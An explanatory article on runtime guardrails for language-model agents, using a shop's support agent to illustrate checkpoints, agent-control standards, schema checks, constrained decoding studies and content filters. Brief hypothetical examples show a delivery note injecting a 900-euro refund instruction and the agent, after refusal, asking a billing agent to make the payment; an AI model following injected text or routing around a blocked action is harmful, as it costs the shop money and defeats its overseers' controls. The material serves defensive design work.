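# Guardrails for language model agents: output format checks, content filters and limits on iterations, tools and collaborators

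## What an agent guardrail is and where it acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model can output a request for a tool, such as a database lookup or a function that sends email. Ordinary software, called the runtime, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then generates its next step. Everything the agent does outside the conversation passes through the runtime. A guardrail is a check or limit that the runtime applies to the agent's inputs, outputs, actions, or permission to continue.

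For example, a shop might use an agent for customer support. The agent has three tools: `look_up_order` returns the details of an order, `issue_refund` pays money back to a customer, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. It may also consult a billing agent, which deals with invoices and disputed charges.

### The loop and its checkpoints

A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The loop then runs roughly like this:

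1. The runtime receives the message. It can inspect the text before the model gets it, for instance for a pasted card number or a request that has nothing to do with the shop.
2. The runtime joins the message to the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the tools and the earlier conversation, and sends all of it to the model. A check at this point covers the whole context and not just the latest message.
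3. The model responds, either with text for the customer or with a tool call, which is a structured request that the runtime execute a named function with given arguments. Here it is `look_up_order` with the number 4417. Nothing has happened yet, and the runtime can test whether the response is well formed.
4. Before it executes the call, the runtime can compare the tool and the arguments with its rules. Does order 4417 belong to this customer?
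5. The function runs and returns a result. That result is text from outside, and it may contain something that a stranger typed into the delivery notes. The runtime can inspect or trim it before it enters the model's context.
6. The loop goes back to the second step with the result added. The runtime can count rounds, minutes or money, and refuse another round.
7. When the model returns text and no tool call, the loop is over. The runtime can check this final answer before the customer reads it.

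A 2026 Microsoft specification lists nearly the same places: input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and output. It also includes one at startup and one at shutdown. It has no separate point for counting rounds, so a cap on rounds would have to run at one of these eight, with the runtime supplying the count.

The fourth step is the last point at which software can prevent a bad action rather than just detect it. A check on the customer's message or the final answer is further from the harm and may run less often than a developer expects. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. So if the support agent hands the whole conversation to the billing agent, the billing agent's input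 checks do not run, and neither do the support agent's output checks. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

In the same toolkit, an input check can run before the main agent starts or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel shortens the customer's wait, but the agent may already have done some work by the time the check fails.

### Instructions and safety training are something else

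People use the word "guardrail" more loosely than this. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes guardrails as constraints between the user and the model that developers usually set through system prompts. In *guardrails*, a glossary entry for Python programmers, Pozo Ramos defines them as controls "applied around a model rather than baked into it". This is close to the definition above, but the entry also counts careful prompt writing as a guardrail.

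An instruction in the prompt and a check in the runtime fail in very different ways, and only the check is a guardrail. Suppose a shop writes into the system prompt that its agent must never refund more than 100 euros. The model will usually comply, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the refund. According to Microsoft, this is because the instruction sits in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents and tool results, any of which an attacker may have written. If the runtime instead compares the amount with 100 before it executes `issue_refund`, no wording in the conversation can change the result of that comparison, though a persuasive customer might still get around the limit with three refunds of 90 euros. The instruction is still worth having, because a model with the limit in its context will waste fewer rounds on refunds that the runtime would refuse.

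Safety training differs from both, because it changes the model itself. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the results "embedded" rails, and calls the rails that a developer adds at runtime "programmable". Embedding a rail takes many human-labelled examples, and users of the model cannot easily alter it afterwards. For example, a shop that lowers its refund limit can change a number in the runtime the same day, but it cannot retrain the model. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes runtime constraints from methods that alter the training data or the model's architecture.

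Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on their toolkit alone, especially for safety, and did not offer runtime checks as a replacement for training. In their test, gpt-3.5-turbo without added checks blocked 93% of a set of harmful requests. Adding a check on the input and another on the output raised this to almost 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. Although that model is long out of date and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, such checks usually stop more bad items and also block some good ones.

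### Code that decides and models that judge

A deterministic check is code that always gives the same verdict on the same input, for example by comparing an amount with a limit or looking for an address on a list. A judged check uses a model to reach a verdict. The model can be a guard model, which is trained to recognise breaches of a policy, or a general model with a question in its prompt.

Most of the safety checks in NeMo Guardrails relied on a language model's judgment. Its fact-checking rail gives a model evidence and a proposed answer and asks whether the evidence supports the answer, yes or no. Its hallucination rail samples several answers to the same question and asks a model whether they agree, because invented facts are expected to vary between attempts. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a second agent checks whether each request to a support agent is for help with mathematics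 homework, and a line of code stops the run if the result is "true". The code is deterministic, but the check is only as reliable as the second agent's judgment. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes Llama Guard, an early guard model, for having no guaranteed reliability, because its results depend on how well it understands the categories.

Microsoft's specification deliberately separates supplying evidence from reaching a verdict. Classifiers and language model judges supply only the evidence, and a policy written in a rule language turns it into a verdict. According to the README of the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the same policy file and inputs always produce the same verdict, provided that the outside components the policy calls also return the same outputs. Those components include the judges, so if a judge gives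 a different answer on a second reading of the same email, the policy may well return a different verdict.

Deterministic checks can also be wrong, and they make the same error every time. In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to external recipients, and a short rule denies any `send_email` call that would do so. In the shop, this rule would block every email to a customer. The shop instead needs a rule that the recipient must match the address on the order, which code can test. Checking whether the email is rude or promises something the shop never agreed to probably requires a judge. But judges can lack context. Microsoft points out that classifiers often receive a piece of text without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far.

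### What a check can decide

Most often, a check allows the step. It can also block the step, in which case the refund does not happen but the conversation continues. A check can also rewrite the step. In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an agent asks a database for every column of every customer, and the check cuts the query down to the names and ID numbers of 100 customers. The runtime can return the step to the model with a reason and let it retry, or hold the step until a person approves it. It can also stop the run, as in OpenAI's homework example, where the failed check raises an error and the support agent never starts.

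Vendors classify guardrail outcomes differently. Microsoft's announcement lists four verdicts (allow, warn, deny, escalate) and treats redaction as an extra effect. The toolkit's version, which Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* documents, makes rewriting a fifth verdict called "transform". "Warn" lets the step proceed and leaves a record. "Escalate" sends the step to an approval system. If there is none, the runtime must fail closed, meaning that it refuses an action when the check on it fails or cannot be completed. Retry is not on the list, presumably because the runtime does it after a denial.

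### Five kinds of guardrail in the shop

The main kinds of guardrail differ in what they look at, and each catches failures that the others would mostly let through.

| Kind | What goes wrong | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| Check of format and quality | The model calls `issue_refund` with the amount "full price", where the payment system needs a number | Rejects the call and returns the error to the model |
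| Content filter | A draft email to one customer contains another customer's home address | Removes the address or blocks the email |
| Limit on iterations | `look_up_order` keeps returning "try again later", and the model keeps trying | Ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds |
| Limit on tools | A delivery note tells the agent to refund 900 euros on an order of 40 | Refuses any refund above the price of the order |
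| Limit on other agents | After that refusal, the support agent asks the billing agent to make the payment | Lets the support agent put questions to the billing agent but not request payments |

The 900-euro refund shows why one kind of guardrail is not enough. The call is well formed, contains nothing offensive or private, and may come in the first round of the loop, so only a rule about the refund itself stops it. An iteration limit, too, helps only if it stops the path that actually repeats.

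### From toolkits to standards

The first toolkits were built for chatbots. NeMo Guardrails, which Nvidia described in October 2023, is a proxy between the user and the model. A developer writes permitted conversations as "flows" in a small language called Colang. When a message arrives, the runtime finds the most similar example messages in a database and gives them to the model, which assigns the new message a short label such as "ask about politics". If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step, which may be a polite refusal. Otherwise, the model generates the next step. The flows are fixed, but applying them correctly depends on the model labelling the message correctly.

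Guardrails AI, the other well-known toolkit of that period, was more modular. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a collection of ready-made "validators", each for a particular type of risk, which developers download from a hub. According to the same survey, Guardrails AI checked only outputs, while NeMo Guardrails also checked inputs.

Neither design had much to do with refunds. As agents gained tools, each agent framework added its own places to attach a check. Microsoft complains that an organisation using several frameworks has to rewrite the same policy for each one.

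Security guidance moved in the same direction. In December 2025 OWASP (2025), an open community for software security, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. HUMAN Security, a vendor, reports that the list opens with two design principles, observability and "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains least agency as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This principle goes further than the older one of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs. The support agent may need permission to issue refunds, but that doesn't mean it should issue them unsupervised. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's separate 2026 list for language model applications.

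Two attempts to standardise the checkpoints followed in 2026, within weeks of each other, and both have the initials ACS.

The Agent Control Standard came out on May 27. Forkast credits its development to the security company Zenity, and by early September it had moved to OWASP (OWASP, 2026). It specifies hooks, which are points where the agent's host must call a separate "guardian agent" before an action goes ahead. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for a vendor that contributed to the standard, lists hooks including user messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and the start of a sub-agent. Two further parts of the standard cover a common log format and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources. The guardian agent's possible verdicts are not quite settled, since the launch release has allow, deny and modify, while Fogel adds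 "ask" and "defer". In one public copy of the standard's README, the roadmap places a working agent that supports deny and modify several versions away, though that copy may be out of date.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, from June, is narrower and more detailed. It defines the eight checkpoints, the exact data that the runtime must supply at each one, and the possible verdicts, and it includes working code. One policy file should therefore give the same verdict under different frameworks and programming languages. The software only returns a verdict, which the runtime must enforce. It also keeps no memory between calls, so the runtime must send all the relevant history each time. For example, a policy against three refunds of 90 euros works only if the runtime includes the earlier refunds.

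The Agent Control Standard has a hook for when one agent starts another. Microsoft's fixed list of eight points has no equivalent, so a consultation with the billing agent would get its own check only if the runtime presents it as a tool call. Both are early drafts. The Agent Control Standard is at version 0.1.0, and Microsoft says its public preview may still change.

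## Checking the format and quality of outputs

The payment system behind `issue_refund` cannot act on a sentence. It needs an order number and an amount, in fields whose names it recognises. Developers therefore ask the model for JSON, a text format in which braces enclose named fields, and they describe the JSON they will accept in a schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. For a refund in whole euros, it could look like this:

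```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  }
}
```

The output `{"order_id": 4417, "amount": 40}` fits this schema. The output `{"order_id": 4417, "amount": "full price"}` fails because the amount is text, and a request with no amount or with an extra field also fails.

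The runtime can let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it is wrong. Alternatively, the software that generates the text can block every token that would break the schema, which prevents malformed requests.

### Generate, validate and retry

In a retry loop, the model writes its answer and the runtime parses it into data that a program can use. Parsing fails if, say, a brace is missing. A validator then compares the data with the schema. If either step fails, the runtime adds the error to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop might never end without a limit on iterations. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), an evaluation of such "repair loops" in software engineering, defines them as ending either with a valid result or, at the iteration limit, with an error.

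*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, includes code for a loop that validates a model's output and retries if it is invalid. The loop allows three retries after the first attempt. After each failed validation, it sends the model a message that its JSON was invalid, followed by a list of the errors. If the call itself fails, for instance because the provider is down, the loop stops at once. The code also logs the raw output and error type for every attempt, which is useful because a count of final successes doesn't show how many attempts they took.

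An error message such as "`amount`: expected an integer, found the text 'full price'" is much more helpful than "Invalid JSON". *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that a validator report where the failure occurred, what it found and what it expected, and leave out anything it cannot determine. On a subset of 15 games, success with raw error output stayed flat from four calls to eight. With structured feedback, a Llama model kept improving up to six calls. Presenting the same feedback as named fields or as prose made little difference.

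### How much retries help

Suppose 90% of attempts pass. If attempts were independent, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. With up to three attempts, each request would need an average of only 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 calls.

But real attempts share a model, a prompt and a customer's message, so whatever caused the first failure is usually still there for the second. Suppose 5% of customers ask for store credit, which the schema has no field for, and the model never produces valid output for them. The other 95% of requests pass each attempt with probability 0.947, so the first-attempt pass rate is still 90%. After three attempts, the share of requests that have failed every time is

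0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

This is 5%, fifty times the figure for independent attempts, and a hundred more retries would barely change it. More generally, if *q* is the failure probability of a particular request, the share of requests that fail three times is the average of *q*³. This is at least the cube of the average *q*, and equals it only when every request is equally hard.

The loop in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* runs by default at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Sending the same prompt again would therefore mostly reproduce the same failure, and only the added error message makes the next attempt different. A good message can give the second attempt better odds than the first, so the true failure rate could in principle fall below 0.1%. Developers shouldn't assume this, but they can check by logging the share of requests that still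 fail after each attempt.

Retries can also hide a problem. After receiving an error that `amount` must be an integer, the model may supply an integer it has no basis for. That integer would pass the format check, so the mistake would be harder to notice than "full price", which the payment system could not use.

### Constrained decoding

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities before the pick. The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine how a valid output may continue. Then, at every step, it sets the probability of each token the grammar forbids to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and samples from them.

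Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula. Let *x* be everything in the model's context, including any reasoning it has already written. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the token at step *t*, *s<sub><t</sub>* the output so far, and *V<sub>C</sub>* the set of permitted tokens. Then

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(v \mid x, s_{<t})$$

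The symbol **1**[…] equals one for a permitted token and zero for any other. *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability the model had given to permitted tokens.

The table below shows a refund request with invented probabilities. In this example, each piece of text is a single token, though real systems often split such pieces further, and the grammar fixes the order of the fields.

| Output so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted next | After masking |
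|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{` 0.40 | `{` | `{` 1.00 |
| `{` | `"order_id":` 0.90, `"id":` 0.10 | `"order_id":` | `"order_id":` 1.00 |
| `{"order_id":` | `4417` 0.99, `"4417"` 0.01 | a number | `4417` 1.00 |
| `{"order_id":4417` | `,"amount":` 1.00 | more digits or `,"amount":` | `,"amount":` 1.00 |
| `{"order_id":4417,"amount":` | `"full price"` 0.64, `40` 0.30, `90` 0.06 | a positive number | `40` 0.83, `90` 0.17 |
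| `{"order_id":4417,"amount":40` | `}` 0.95, `0` 0.03, `euros` 0.02 | more digits or `}` | `}` 0.97, `0` 0.03 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the rows gives the model about a 0.10 probability of producing exactly this correct request without the mask, and about 0.81 with it. The fifth row shows the risk of using the mask. It removed "full price" and spread its probability over the remaining numbers in proportion, so the probability of the wrong amount, 90, rose from 6% to 17%. In the last row, the mask still permits another digit, so it would also allow a refund of 400 euros.

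Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. Masking divides the original probability of a complete permitted answer by the product of all the *Z<sub>t</sub>* along its path. Every *Z<sub>t</sub>* is at most one, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. The result also holds if the software always takes the most probable token, because a correct token that was already the most probable remains so if the mask permits it.

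The proof mainly requires that the constraint permit the correct answer and that the comparison keep the prompt and any earlier reasoning the same. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a constraint that excludes the expected answer. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then banned both words and permitted only synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points. In the shop, a schema that can't express "no refund is due" would have a similar effect, because any valid output would have to contain a refund.

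The guarantee of valid output also depends on the model finishing its output. With masking on, only 88.4% of one small model's outputs on a set of arithmetic problems in the same study were parseable JSON, probably because some reached the token limit before the closing brace.

Masking also slows generation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 for two 8-billion-parameter models on a current serving engine. Verma had expected at least a factor of two, based on older software that paused at every token to compute the mask. Developers who run an open model can turn on masking in the serving software, but with most commercial models it is available only through the provider's "structured output" mode.

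### A valid request for the wrong amount

The output `{"order_id": 4417, "amount": 90}` passes every check so far, even if the customer's broken order cost 40 euros. A schema describes what a refund request looks like but doesn't include what this customer paid.

Output that fits the required format often contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting JSON with a verified answer. On text passages, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were correct in every field. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right on text, 67.2% on text extracted from page images and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. In one meeting, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned the plausible range "25 to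 35".

These scores are probably too harsh. A value is marked wrong if it is "United States" where the answer key has "American", or if the items in a list are in a different order. The company that ran the benchmark also ranked a model of its own, which came sixth overall. But neither problem explains how a model can get the format almost perfect and so many values wrong.

Verma tested tool calls on a public benchmark that checks whether a call names the right function with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid JSON every time even without schema enforcement, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy (55.5% and 54.5%). For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suspects that the model had already been getting these extra calls right, but in a form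 that the parser rejected.

The models differed more in how often they refrained from calling a tool when no available function applied. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases, and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A format check would not have caught the calls Mistral-7B wrongly made in the rest.

### Checks beyond the schema

The schema can also include some further rules. A maximum of 1,000 on `amount` would block a refund of 4,000 euros, and if all order numbers have four digits, the schema can require that too. Nguyen and colleagues call such rules validity constraints, as opposed to format constraints, and tested the two separately. In one task, Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning in free text and then answering in JSON. Its accuracy was 53.6% when only the JSON format was enforced and 71.0% when the answer also had to contain exactly four letters. In one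 case, a model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "oyaa". Such rules work only when the developer knows something about the answer in advance, and a four-letter rule still allows four wrong letters.

Cross-field rules compare parts of the same output. For example, the item amounts in a refund request must add up to the total, and the refund should be zero if the customer chose a replacement. A few lines of ordinary code can check these rules after parsing, and any error can go back to the model like other errors. Rules that compare a tool's arguments with outside records, such as the price on the order, are limits on tools.

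When the agent answers a question about the shop's returns policy, the runtime can require a citation for each claim, such as a document's identifier and a short quotation from it. Code can then check that the agent retrieved the document and that the quotation appears in it word for word. This catches invented sources, but not a real quotation that is unrelated to the claim.

The natural way to check generated code is to run tests on it. A failing test also provides unusually good feedback, because it can show the line, the expected result and the actual result. However, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* notes that the model gets no feedback about faults that the visible tests miss.

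Developers use a second model to grade qualities that code cannot measure. Two especially common questions are whether the answer is complete and whether the sources support it. It is better to ask these separately, because an answer can pass one and fail the other. For example, a reply that mentions the 30-day return period but not the customer's duty to pay for postage is supported but incomplete. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for data taken from documents. It counts an omission when the output lacks a value that is in the document, and a hallucination when the output has a value where the document has none. It also sets a different standard for each field, such as an exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount, and a model's judgment on whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same company.

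The fact-checking rail in NeMo Guardrails is a simple grader that checks whether an answer is supported. A more careful version would split the answer into single claims and check each one against the passage it cites. The grader can also be wrong. When Singh and colleagues built their benchmark, people wrote the reference answers and a model reviewed them for missing fields and unsupported values, but about 3% of the sampled text answers still had errors. A grader that returns a score also needs a pass mark, and raising it blocks more good answers as well as more bad ones. Each grading adds a model call, so it makes sense to run the schema and coded rules first and grade only the outputs that pass.

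### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over whether structured output makes models worse at reasoning. It compared free text with a provider's JSON mode, with format instructions in the prompt, and with a two-step method in which the model answers in prose and then converts the answer. Strict formats could lower performance on reasoning tasks, while the two-step method did about as well as free text. On classification, where the model only picks a label, strict formats could help, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly on one such task in JSON mode. The models tested are long out of date, but the paper is still the usual source for the claim that structured output harms reasoning.

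Later studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Enforcement changed many outputs, raising the share in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but had little effect on accuracy. Just three of the 72 combinations of model, task and format lost accuracy only when the format was enforced.

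Verma reached the opposite conclusion on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 3.4. Enforcing JSON then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The accuracy of a third model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 4.4 points, though Verma considers that result noisy.

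Nguyen and colleagues agree with *The Format Tax*. They tested models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and found that, with the same prompt and expected format, accuracy was as good or better with enforcement. They too used GSM8K, along with Qwen3-8B and a slightly older Llama, so some of their results can be set beside Verma's. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Study and model | JSON asked for | JSON enforced |
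|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 90.9 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 42.1 | 71.8 |

Enforcement lowers one Llama model's score by 25 points and raises a closely related model's score by 30. The prompts differ, and the enforced schema in the second study also required an integer, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the opposite results.

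In the left-hand column, Qwen3-8B is 95% accurate in one study and 57% accurate in the other on the same kind of problem, so the two studies must count failures differently. Nguyen and colleagues use a strict parser. If a model wraps correct JSON in a Markdown code fence, which chat models often do, they count the output as wrong. Gemma2-9B scored 0% when they asked for JSON and 86.7% when they enforced it, because almost none of its unforced outputs parsed. They acknowledge that this strictness may seem harsh, but argue that a schema has to permit every format the developer would accept. That is a fair condition for the proof, but a real runtime can strip a code fence with one line of code, so much of the measured gain is available without constrained decoding.

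The most likely explanation for Verma's 25-point loss is that the model had less room to reason before answering. A model that is asked for JSON, but not forced to produce it, can work through the problem first and put the JSON at the end. If the mask applies from the first token and the schema only has a field for the answer, the model has to answer before doing any reasoning. Verma's chapter does not give the schema, so this can't be confirmed for that experiment.

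Other results fit this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used a schema with a `reason` field before the `answer` field, and Llama3-8B scored the 71.8% in the table with it. The same model scored 77.8% when it reasoned in free text and the mask applied only to a short JSON answer at the end. The gap was much larger on the task of joining last letters, where the model scored 2.0% with reasoning inside the JSON and 71.0% with free reasoning first. Stronger models lose much less. On that task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% with reasoning inside the JSON and 95.7% with free reasoning first.

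Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the same order in small models. The four models tested gave correct answers 26.8% of the time when the schema had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and packaged the answer afterwards. The test had only 20 examples per type of task, and Ray treats the results as design guidance rather than proof.

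Ray's best-known result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had to turn requests such as "schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo" into calendar calls. It got 91.5% of 200 calls right when the prompt alone asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, including one where the 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes. A lack of room to reason can't be the cause, because the prompt demanded JSON and nothing else in both conditions.

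Masking as the formula describes it can't be the cause either. All 200 calls were already valid without enforcement, so a mask that removes only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to remove. The outputs should have stayed nearly the same, as they did for Llama and Mistral in Verma's tool-call test. Something else must have changed. The compiled grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for instance about spacing or field order, or the serving software may have behaved differently in constrained mode. Ray had to patch one serving engine to get it running, and another small model's accuracy under the same schema differed between two engines. The 43.5-point loss is therefore good evidence that switching on enforcement can break a working system, but weak evidence that constraints themselves make small models less accurate.

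Large schemas can also cause providers' structured-output modes to fail. Ferguson and colleagues asked six 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with structured-output modes. These modes are meant to guarantee valid output, but the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mostly because the providers refused to process some schemas. A 31-field résumé schema produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt, but every provider rejected it in structured mode. A 369-field schema for financial reports produced no valid output with either method.

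When the providers accepted the schema, accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others. GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% of fields correct on credit agreements, while GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. This is doubtful, since software applies the mask that enforces the grammar after the model has computed its probabilities. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a model running short of space under a strict grammar cannot skip a required field and has to keep generating until it reaches the limit.

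Enforcing a schema may have little effect on newer commercial models, provided that the provider accepts the schema. Singh and colleagues tested three such models on 115 meeting transcripts. Turning enforcement on changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Valid output became more common for two Gemini models and less common for GPT-5.4.

Most of this evidence comes from models with reasoning turned off. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all disabled it where they could, to keep the comparison clean. A model that reasons in a separate block before answering still has room to reason under a strict schema, provided that the mask starts only after the block ends. It also needs enough tokens to finish reasoning. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, a third of its usual result, because it hit the token limit while still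 reasoning.

In the shop, the support agent can work out the refund in free text and then produce the short request under the schema. Before switching enforcement on, the developer should run a few hundred past tickets with and without it and count the requests that fit the schema but are wrong. Ray recommends tracking this number separately, because a rise in valid outputs can hide a rise in wrong refunds.

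## Filtering harmful, private and off-topic content

A content filter checks text for harmful, private or off-topic material. It can inspect a customer's message, the agent's draft or a document that a tool returned. Format and quality checks only test whether an output is usable, so they would pass a complete, correct and well-formed email to one customer that included another customer's home address.

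### From a standard to a filter

Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to respect customers' privacy. Software cannot apply such a general goal, so someone first has to write a policy, such as "no message may reveal one customer's personal data to another person". The policy then needs categories (addresses, payment details, past orders), with examples of what is allowed and what is not. For instance, the agent may confirm a customer's own address but may not tell a caller where their ex-partner's parcel went. A detector scores each text for each category, and the runtime acts if a score crosses a threshold.

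A filter's usefulness depends heavily on how precisely its rules are worded. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI into rules for testing filters, and asked legal professionals to grade the results. Their grading instructions use the example of a regulation that forbids providers to disclose personal data without explicit consent. The rule "Do not share personal data without user consent" gets five points out of five. "Protect user data when possible" gets two, because it drops the requirement of consent. It would also be nearly useless in a detector, because it doesn't specify when protection is possible.

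Developers decide separately what a filter detects and what happens when it fires. According to Google Cloud's *Guardrails* documentation, a filter in Google's agent builder can make the agent give a fixed reply, write a new reply under special instructions, or pass the conversation to another agent. A shop's agent might delete a card number from a message and carry on, but answer a customer who mentions suicide with a prepared text and a helpline number.

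### Who chooses the categories

For most filters, the vendor chooses which categories of content to detect. Meta trained its Llama Guard 4 model on categories based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. The previous version has 14 categories, ranging from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. An organization that installs such a model gets categories it doesn't need and no coverage of subjects the list leaves out.

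Reasonable people disagree about many of these categories. An underwear shop and a toy shop need different rules on sexual content, and a kitchen shop has to talk about knives. *BELLS-O*, a recent comparison of filters, includes plagiarism and spam among its 11 harm categories. It also counts a question about how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event as harmful, though such events are legal for adults in many countries.

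Laws also differ between countries. Zhao and colleagues extracted 29 risk categories and 157 rules from Chinese sources, but 6 categories and 10 rules from Turkish sources. The length of the documents may explain part of the gap, but one list of categories can't match both countries' laws.

People also disagree about how to apply a given rule. Zhao and colleagues showed annotators a text and a rule and asked whether the text broke it. The annotators agreed with the dataset's label 81.6% of the time on average, and only 72.6% of the time when the text was a model's response near the limit of the rule. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness. But Zhao and colleagues had already discarded every item on which fewer than four of five language models agreed, so real messages may well cause more disagreement.

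Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, lets developers settle part of this disagreement through a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. In strict mode the runtime treats controversial texts as unsafe, and in loose mode it lets them pass.

### Word lists and patterns

The detector that needs the least compute is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It usually finds matches in far less than a millisecond, and a developer can see exactly why it flagged the text. Google Cloud lets developers match whole words, any mention of a string, or a regular expression, which describes a pattern such as "sixteen digits in a row".

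A blocklist that bans "ass" even inside other words will also block messages containing "glass". Matching only whole words fixes this but misses misspellings. Neither method can distinguish the threat "I will kill you" from the question "will this spray kill ants?", because both contain "kill". Blocklists work best for strings that are unwelcome in almost any context, such as slurs or the code name of an unreleased product.

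### Detectors of personal data

Card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses have regular shapes, so a filter can find most of them by pattern matching. The last digit of a card number is a checksum of the others, and testing it rules out nine in ten random strings of digits. If a shop uses 16-digit parcel numbers, the filter will still mistake about one in ten of them for card numbers.

Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so detectors use a small trained model that marks which words belong to a name or an address. The model is slower than pattern matching but still fast. It tends to make mistakes on names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose or Mark, and on names that were rare in its training data. The detector returns the position and type of each item, so the runtime can remove a single phone number and leave the rest of the message.

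A harder problem is that personal data often belongs in the output. The support agent has to include the customer's address in an email confirming a delivery. The detector can find the address but cannot determine whose it is. The runtime can look up the address on the order, so a better check blocks the email only if an address in the draft differs from that one.

Agent frameworks now often include detectors for harmful, private and off-topic content. For example, *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for small models that checks for personal data, toxic language and forbidden topics. Independently measured error rates are harder to find. The *AI Guardrails Index* covers personal data and topic restrictions, but its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrails and lists its own products at the top of most categories.

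### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples and outputs a probability for each category. Many classifiers have well under a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they process a text in a single pass. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured about 0.03 seconds per text for two classifiers with 22 and 86 million parameters, though those two detect attempts to manipulate a model rather than harmful content.

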